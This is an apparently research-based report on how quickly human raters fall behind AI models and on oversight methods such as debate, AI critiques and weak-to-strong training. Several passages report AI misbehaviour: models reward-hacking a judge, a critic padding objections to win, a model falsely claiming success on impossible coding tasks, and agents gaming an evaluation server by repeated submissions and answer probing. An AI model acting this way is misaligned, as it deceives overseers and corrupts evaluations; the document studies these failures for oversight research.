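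Forecasts are uncertain even when the trend is steady. Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 runs from about 166 to 176 points, a spread equal to almost nine months of progress. The index may also overstate the rate of progress that matters for raters. Epoch AI's April report found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Human raters are most useful for that other work.

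The tests used to measure model progress also become less useful as models improve. METR (2026) tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. In January it estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but its test suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

### What past cases can add

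A developer that doesn't yet have a trend of its own can get a rough estimate from past cases. In four board games, developers dropped human examples or expert knowledge between nine months and about four years after the best program that relied on them. Even if a new task were just like those games, four cases are so few that the delay would have a 40% chance of falling outside that range.

The lags are also a poor guide for tasks without a score. Without a replacement like self-play, a company may keep buying human labels long after they stop being accurate. The lags could also be too long for general-purpose models. Each game program learned one game, and researchers took years to find a method that worked for the next, but a new general-purpose model can improve at hundreds of tasks in a single release. On GDPval, the best reported model went from nearly level with professionals to well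 ahead of them within months.

The best base rate comes from similar tasks at the same company. Suppose raters on the bicycle company's earlier products lost an average of 0.08 in the logit each month, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between products. The company can average this with its new measurement, giving each figure a weight of 1 divided by its squared error:

combined slope = (0.08 / 0.04² + 0.10 / 0.03²) / (1 / 0.04² + 1 / 0.03²) ≈ 0.093

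The estimate rises from 7 months to about 7½. With only three monthly tests, the error on the new slope would be about 0.085 instead of 0.03, which would make the combined slope 0.084 and the estimate about 8 months. The company's past results therefore affect the estimate more when it has little new data, which is when a trend line is most likely to be misleading.

### What would lengthen the estimate

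Training raters raises their starting accuracy. Practice raised the logit of accuracy by 0.46 for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. If raters' logit falls by 0.1 a month, a gain of that size adds between four and five months. Because the gain happens only once, a second course is unlikely to add as much time as the first unless training also slows the decline.

Tools can also help raters. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or the same people without it. A developer should measure aided and unaided raters separately, since a tool that improves along with the model could change how quickly raters fall behind as well as where they start.

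A developer can also keep its hardest tasks for experts. If the experts start at 85% accuracy and lose 0.1 in log-odds a month, they will take about 13 months to fall to a threshold of 60%. If their higher fees raise the threshold to 70%, they will reach it in about 9 months. Moving hard tasks to experts also makes the ordinary raters look better, because their remaining tasks are easier. The developer should keep the mix of test pairs constant, or it may mistake this for a real improvement.

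### What automated AI research could change

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so any projection based on past years could underestimate the pace of progress. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

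*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A developer should not simply halve its estimate in response. If it measured its raters' decline during the past few months, the slope already includes any acceleration in its own model over that time, and only further acceleration would shorten the estimate. Suppose the pace keeps doubling every 12 months. If T is the number of months left at today's pace, the corrected figure is:

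months left = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.058 × T)

Accounting for acceleration shortens the bicycle company's estimate from 7 months to about 6, but it shortens an estimate of 36 months to fewer than 20. Acceleration therefore matters much more to a developer planning to rely on its experts for years than to one whose raters are already close to the threshold.

It is uncertain whether the pace will keep doubling. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Governments or the laboratories might deliberately slow development, which would give raters more time.

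### What forecasts of AI progress imply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

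Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

These forecasts are about doing work, but judging work is also a task, so AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably judge most work better than they do, except where a person's own preference is the standard. The forecasts therefore suggest a rough upper limit on how long expert raters will stay ahead. Suppose a developer's trend suggests its experts will stay ahead for three more years, but the developer believes there is an even chance of such AI by the end of 2027. Its median estimate of the time left should then be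 no more than about 13 months.

How much weight to give the forecasts is a matter of judgement, and they have erred in both directions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

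Forecasts can also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's August forecast hardly changed, and the group said it had become somewhat more confident. Yet under its most aggressive August model, there was less than a 4% chance of the amount of AI-driven acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November. Its methods for dating a superhuman AI researcher now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

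Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that when forecasters extrapolate the length of coding tasks AI can complete, nobody knows what length would be enough to replace a software engineer. Predicting the shelf life of preference data is easier in this respect, because a developer can work out its own threshold from what its labels and mistakes cost.

### How often to measure again

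A reasonable estimate is that the preferences of the bicycle company's raters will stay useful for about 7 more months, but it could be as few as 3 or as many as 20. The company should have a replacement ready within 3 months, because the 7-month estimate is as likely to be too late as too early.

The company should test its raters again whenever it releases a new model or retrains the current one, and whenever the model's benchmark scores jump or the kind of work it does changes. Otherwise, a useful rule is to wait no longer between tests than a third of the shortest plausible time left, which here means testing every month. If that shortest time were a year, testing every four months would be enough.

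The company must also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Small differences near the threshold take many pairs to detect. Showing that raters with 62% accuracy are above 60% would take about 2,400 pairs. If the company tests 400 pairs each time and stops as soon as it cannot show that its raters are above the threshold, it will usually stop when their accuracy is about 65%, after 5 months instead of 7. Testing 1,600 pairs would let it continue for about another month, which is worthwhile only if that month of labels is worth more than the cost of the 1,200 additional pairs in each test.

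## Helping raters judge work beyond their unaided ability

The bicycle company's raters may stay useful for longer than the estimated 7 months if they have help. An AI assistant can point out faults, two models can argue opposite sides, or the model can write its work in a form that is easier to check. Such help postpones the judgement crossover only if raters who have it judge better than the model does alone, not just better than unaided raters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these methods, known as scalable oversight, in production.

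### Sandwiching

Researchers can only measure whether help works on tasks where somebody knows the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, using whatever method the researchers are testing. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
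2. They stop when they are confident that the model's work is good.
3. Experts check the work and compare it with what the model produces under expert supervision.
4. The researchers improve the method and start again.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice. The goal is a method that non-experts can get right the first time, because nobody will be able to carry out the third step once models surpass the experts.

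Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in which participants could only chat with the model, and known answers replaced the experts. Five people per task answered 100 questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. With the model's help, they scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. These results leave out one person per task who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions). Excluding them was reasonable because the design requires non-experts, but it left only four people per task.

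The participants may not have been judging the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone spotting a mistake, but it will no longer beat the model once the model knows everything its raters know.

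Later researchers have made the design more like ordinary work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts with little software experience guide a model as it writes the requirements for a product.

### AI critiques

A critique, which is a written list of faults in a piece of work, can help raters because checking a fault usually takes less skill than finding it. For example, a rater who would never notice that repair instructions leave out a washer can check the parts diagram once an assistant points out the omission.

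Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. Raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws, and in summaries that people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise. This suggests that critics can keep up as models improve. But the models could often detect a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, and the gap between these abilities did not clearly close as the models got larger.

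OpenAI then built a critic model for code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained the critic on those rankings. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

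The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer false alarms. The contractors helped mostly by deleting bad comments and seldom added new ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic complained about an answer, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that it had a serious problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison may slightly overstate the critic's benefit, because false complaints may have persuaded some raters. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing raters invented complaints about sound answers.

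False alarms become a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty sets of repair instructions and 20% of sound ones. If 10 sets in 100 are faulty, the critic flags 8 of those and 18 sound ones, so 31% of its warnings are correct. If the model improves until only 2 sets in 100 are faulty, about 8% of the warnings are correct, and raters will be tempted to ignore the critic altogether.

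Running several critics finds more errors than running one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them, and all the models together caught 83.3%. People still noticed different things from the models, making 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or overall worth. Repeating a review can also help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 proposed code changes in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 44%. F1 is a score that falls when reviewers miss real problems or report false ones.

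### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model defend different answers to a question. They exchange written arguments and replies for a fixed number of rounds, and then a weaker judge picks the winner. When developers use debate for training, the winner earns the reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the model would learn that true answers win.

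Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many studies the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text in question, because the debaters brought out the relevant passages. It helped less when the judge could read the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI judges assess mathematics, code and logic with all the material in view, and found smaller gains. Debate therefore helped judges who lacked information much more than judges who had it but lacked the skill to use it.

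Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that human fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves, were no more accurate when shown one AI argument for each verdict.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. It had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

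Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But people who began mostly wrong would also have risen from 41% to 50% if they had switched to guessing, so over half of the gain could come from debate making them doubt their beliefs. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged these debates and 80 judged consultancies, few enough that the 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

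An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for labeling. Even if the errors were random, a developer would need about 43 times as many labels as it would from perfect raters. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which would reduce the multiple to about 11. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Verdicts from people who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all verdicts.

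AI judges gained less consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. A debate format that works with AI judges may therefore not work with a developer's raters, and vice versa.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate can work even when the judge lacks skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, given the problem, the solution and the arguments. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The first two rows are logic puzzles and the rest are programming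 problems.

| Strong model and judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (may be chance) |
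| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs with no clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's view without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before running debates. The developer may not need full debates, because a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

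### Training with debate

Judging finished answers is easier than judging a model that is being trained to get favorable verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a smaller, fixed model. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

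The lasting accuracy matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. But the method only worked with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Human raters often have the same bias. The limit can also prevent a critic from properly explaining a complicated fault.

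### Smaller parts and checkable solutions

Another approach is to split a task into parts that raters can check and combine the verdicts. This suits fact-checking, where a long answer contains many separate claims that someone can look up. It is less useful when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together, as with brake-repair instructions where each step may be right but the order is dangerous.

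Recchia and colleagues tested a program that split each AI answer into facts, checked these with web searches and used the results to choose an answer. On questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, it did no better than asking the model directly.

Half of a group of 106 freelancers received an AI-written list of points to research for each question. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help. Choosing what to check may therefore require expertise that raters lack.

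A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to follow. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a small model (the verifier) judges whether they are right. Over repeated rounds, the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can evaluate. This discourages the kind of tangled code that Wen and colleagues' model learned to write. However, Elasky and colleagues point out that such games reward clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. Raters may find a clear argument more convincing even when it starts from a false assumption.

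### Errors in work that is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods may fail on the work where developers most need them. In the plan it examines, AI agents research how to make their successors safe, and people use the results to decide whether to deploy the next system. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it.

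Their argument applies to other work that is hard to check. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Combining evidence is also difficult, even when reviewers have judged each piece correctly. Several studies that rest on the same false assumption can all be wrong for the same reason, and agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or splitting tasks into parts will solve this problem, because neither has a good way to account for links between pieces of evidence.

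This is an argument, not an experiment. Its examples of bad behaviour, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success on 29% of attempts at an impossible coding task, are cases that people caught. They show that models make false claims, but not how many get past reviewers. Reviewers can also correct mistakes later in fields where those mistakes soon become obvious. The bicycle company will hear from customers whose brakes fail, whereas a developer might discover that a powerful system is unsafe only after deploying it.

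### Whether raters are only deferring

A rater who always accepts an assistant's verdict will be exactly as accurate as the assistant. A developer could then see its raters' accuracy rise with every new model and conclude that the help was working, even though the raters were contributing nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer.

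In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two experiments, 192 people answered hard questions with help from an AI model. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, still below the 75% the model scored alone. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, and did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In the second experiment, the freelancers saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as the freelancers. Two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but seeing the AI's answer did not clearly help, and it may have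 made some of the best researchers less accurate.

Overall accuracy cannot reveal deference. Suppose the bicycle company's assistant is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and two groups of raters use it:

| | Right when the assistant is right | Right when the assistant is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who defer | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Raters who judge | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |

To tell these groups apart, the company needs to have the assistant argue for the worse output on a random share of the test pairs, as a control. Raters who defer will get nearly all of those pairs wrong, while raters who judge for themselves will do about as well as they would unaided. If the company doesn't know which outputs are better, it can choose at random which one the assistant supports. If raters then pick output A 90% of the time when the assistant supports A and 20% of the time when it supports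 B, the assistant's choice of side has shifted their verdicts by 70 percentage points.

A model may argue less convincingly for an answer it was told to defend than for a mistake it made by itself, so the company should also look at the assistant's natural mistakes. A second control group should see only the assistant's verdict. If raters who also see its critique or argument do no better than this group, the explanation isn't helping them.

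Jain and colleagues show how a developer can reduce deference. They tested nine kinds of help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no harm where it was wrong. Developers could therefore sensibly start with an assistant that provides evidence without a verdict.

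### How large a gap each method can bridge

No study has found how far a model can get ahead of its raters before each method stops working. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a critic helped a judge that solved 50 percentage points fewer problems than the strong model, but not judges that were 9 and 13 points behind. The gap in problem-solving ability is therefore a poor predictor of whether critiques will help. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model it helped train reached 75%. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, though an extra round of debate made up for this. Neither study used human judges. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight usually fails at a gap of 400 rating points.

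There is less evidence on people. OpenAI's contractors could use a critic that found more bugs than they did, but they were experienced programmers reviewing short code. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study knew far less than the debating model and did only slightly better than chance. There is no good estimate of how large a gap in ability human raters can bridge with task splitting or checkable solutions.

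A developer can still convert a measured gain in accuracy into extra months of useful ratings. Search results and quotations raised the average accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters from 69.3% to 73.3%, a rise of 0.2 in the logit. If the bicycle company's raters gained as much and continued to lose 0.1 a month, they would stay useful for about two months longer. The company could not simply add these two months to the four or five that practice might bring, because once Jain and colleagues' raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer made them more accurate. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

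## Getting value from labels given by overtaken raters

This kind of help only delays when raters fall below the threshold. Their labels can still be useful after that, because a model trained on labels sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels. Whether it does depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make and how the developer uses the labels.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with small models standing in for human raters. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and this comparison model that training on weak labels closes:

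PGR = (accuracy from weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy from true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

In an experiment on recognising what was in photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 64.2%, and the strong model trained on true labels 74.9%. With the supervisor's labels, the strong model therefore gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points it could have gained with true labels, a PGR of about 42%. A higher PGR does not always mean higher accuracy. A less capable model in the same experiment had a PGR of 58% but was right only 60.7% of the time, because even true labels would have raised it only to 63.7%.

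A strong model can outperform its supervisor because it learned much of the task in earlier training. The labels only need to show it which of its abilities the developer wants it to use.

On 22 language tasks, the strongest models often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, the typical PGR was about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 80% by also rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels.

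Results were much worse on the preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Suppose the bicycle company's raters are right 60% of the time, and a reward model trained on true labels would be right 90% of the time. With a PGR of 10%, a reward model trained on the raters' labels would be right only 63% of the time. With a PGR of 50%, it would be right 75% of the time.

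Burns and colleagues improved the PGR on preference data by 10 to 20 points by first training the strong model on the text of the answers, without the labels. These results are from 2023, but they show that ordinary preference training does not produce a model much better than its supervisor.

### How varied mistakes cancel out

A chess model can outplay the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in online games played only by people rated below a certain limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

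The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among three blunders. A model that copies this mix of moves exactly will play the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always plays the most common move will play it every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that copies the mix exactly cannot beat the best player it learned from.

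The vote fails when the most common move is a blunder, just as a majority vote of raters fails when they share a bias. The method also stopped working when the training games came from better players. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and found that their dataset became less varied as the rating limit rose.

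### Better methods, found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. A small language model supervised a larger, newer one on preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

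One of the agents' simpler methods, which had a PGR of 0.68, works like this:

1. The weak supervisor labels every pair and records how confident it is in each label.
2. The developer trains the strong model on the more confident half of the labels, going through them twice.
3. The developer continues training the same model on all the labels, going through them three times and making adjustments half as large as before.

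The confident labels should be right more often, so the strong model first learns whatever pattern they share. The smaller adjustments then let it learn from the doubtful labels without losing that pattern. Training only on confident labels was one of the methods tried earlier, none of which got above 0.23.

The method works only if confidence predicts accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor's confidence should match its accuracy, and that the strong model should not train on weak labels for too long. Human raters can report confidence too. In Carro and colleagues' debate study, the most confident verdicts were right more often than the rest, so a developer could have trained on those first.

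Weighting labels by confidence can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on some of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. They then multiplied each pair's influence on the strong model's training by 2p − 1, where p is the probability the small model gave to its own choice, so a pair with p = 0.5 had no influence. With 20% of the human labels, this method produced a model whose answers a separate reward model rated above the original model's 70.3% of the time, against 69.7% for ordinary training on all the labels. Each figure came from a single run, so the two methods were about equal. The benefit also tended to shrink as the strong model got larger, which is discouraging for a developer whose model is moving further ahead of its raters.

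The agents' PGR of 0.97 is probably too high. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have found methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to infer the correct answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company disqualified entries that relied on cheating. The best method also worked on new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the second-best method made programming results worse.

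The agents' methods have not yet worked on a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used preference data for Claude Sonnet 4 to test one method that had reached 0.78 in the original experiment. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by checking which answer the strong model already favours, and Sonnet's preferences were too slight to help. The researchers measured these preferences in only one way, so a more careful attempt might do better.

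The agents also needed correct labels to find out which methods worked, though they did not train on them. A developer with overtaken raters may not have such labels. The developer could search for a method using tasks with known answers and then apply it to tasks without them, but the Sonnet test shows that a method can stop working when the model and data change.

### Learning from the difference between two poor answers

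A developer may also have old pairs of answers that its raters judged when they could still tell which was better. Both answers may now be worse than anything the current model would write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that such pairs can still improve the model, as long as it learns from the comparison instead of copying the better answer.

Their clearest demonstration used the artificial goal of writing as many bold headings as possible. The original model wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to copy answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it instead to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings it hardly changed. The model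 had learned from the comparisons that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. Old comparisons can similarly push a model too far in a direction that was once an improvement.

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on general ability. They took a model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks and trained it to prefer a smaller model's answers to those of an even smaller one. They assumed that the larger of these two models had written the better answer, without having anyone judge the pairs. GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time. The training raised the average to 63.4. The model's original developers had used answers from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and training on their data gave an average of 63.0.

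A simplified mathematical model shows why this can work. Picture each AI model as an arrow, and measure its quality by the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the correct one, so that 1 is perfect. Suppose two weak models have qualities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the model in training has a quality of 0.8. Copying either weak model could make it worse. But the better weak model points more towards the correct answer than the other does, so the difference between their arrows also points partly in the right direction. Geng and colleagues prove that learning from this difference will very probably help if the models have enough dimensions and:

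(better quality − worse quality) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

Here s is the quality of the model being trained. Overlap measures how far the difference between the weak models points towards mistakes this model already makes. With the numbers above, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.36, so the overlap must be below 0.09. If s rises to 0.95, the overlap must be below about 0.02, so old pairs become riskier to use as the model improves.

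The overlap is usually close to zero when mistakes are unrelated. It could be much larger if the raters who chose the better answers preferred long ones and the current model is already wordy.

Gains from training grew with the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Some pairs written by very large models made the trained model worse, possibly because both answers were much better than its own and training made it less likely to write either.

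Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found something similar when one model learned from another. A model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition fell to about 50% when it imitated a smaller model that scored 51.3%. They then compared the smaller model before and after its own reinforcement learning and trained the larger one only on what had changed, which raised its score to 63.1%.

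Overtaken raters could therefore still usefully compare outputs from older or smaller models, where they can see the difference, and the developer could train its current model on those comparisons. Geng and colleagues suggest that labels on human-level work might help train superhuman models in this way, but they did not test this.

### Old corrections for a newer translation model

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real human data that a newer model has largely overtaken. The data comes from translation at Amazon, where people had corrected the output of older systems. The newer model's translations are already better than the corrected text in most respects, but the corrections still fix some of the model's faults.

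The researchers define preference data as stale if, in a non-negligible share of examples, the preferred output is better than the current model's on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the others. In their Hindi data, the preferred outputs were better mainly in style and fluency. Editors had replaced formal words with the conversational ones the company's style guide requires, but kept much of the old system's wording. The corrected text was closer to the old system's translation in 55% of cases and to the newer model's in 24%.

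Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make a model copy such text because it looks only at the gap between the two outputs. For each output, it calculates:

r = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a constant. Training raises r for the preferred output relative to r for the rejected one. Suppose r rises by 1.0 for the corrected translation and by 0.2 for the uncorrected one. The gap grows by 0.8, but the model has become more likely to write a correction that is worse than its own translation. The gap would also grow by 0.8 if r fell by 0.2 for the corrected translation and by 1.0 for the uncorrected one. Both changes reduce the DPO loss by the same amount.

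StalePO makes three changes. It first replaces the DPO penalty with one that favours lowering the probability of both outputs, and of the rejected output more:

preference penalty = σ(r_preferred) − σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reducing the first term makes the model less likely to write the corrected text, and reducing the whole expression also widens the gap between the two outputs. So the model learns to avoid the old system's fault without learning to copy the correction.

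Pushing both outputs down could also damage the model's own good translations. StalePO adds an anchor, a penalty that applies only when the model becomes less likely to write the translation it produced before training. Finally, it compares the model's choice of each word with what the original model would have chosen, because a total for the whole sentence can hide large changes to a few words.

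The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each Hindi translation on seven quality dimensions. The table shows the percentage-point change in pass rates.

| Training method | Passed all seven checks | Passed the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Lowering both outputs | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Lowering both outputs, with the anchor | +7.4 | −6.4 |
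| StalePO, with all three changes | +14.9 | −5.4 |

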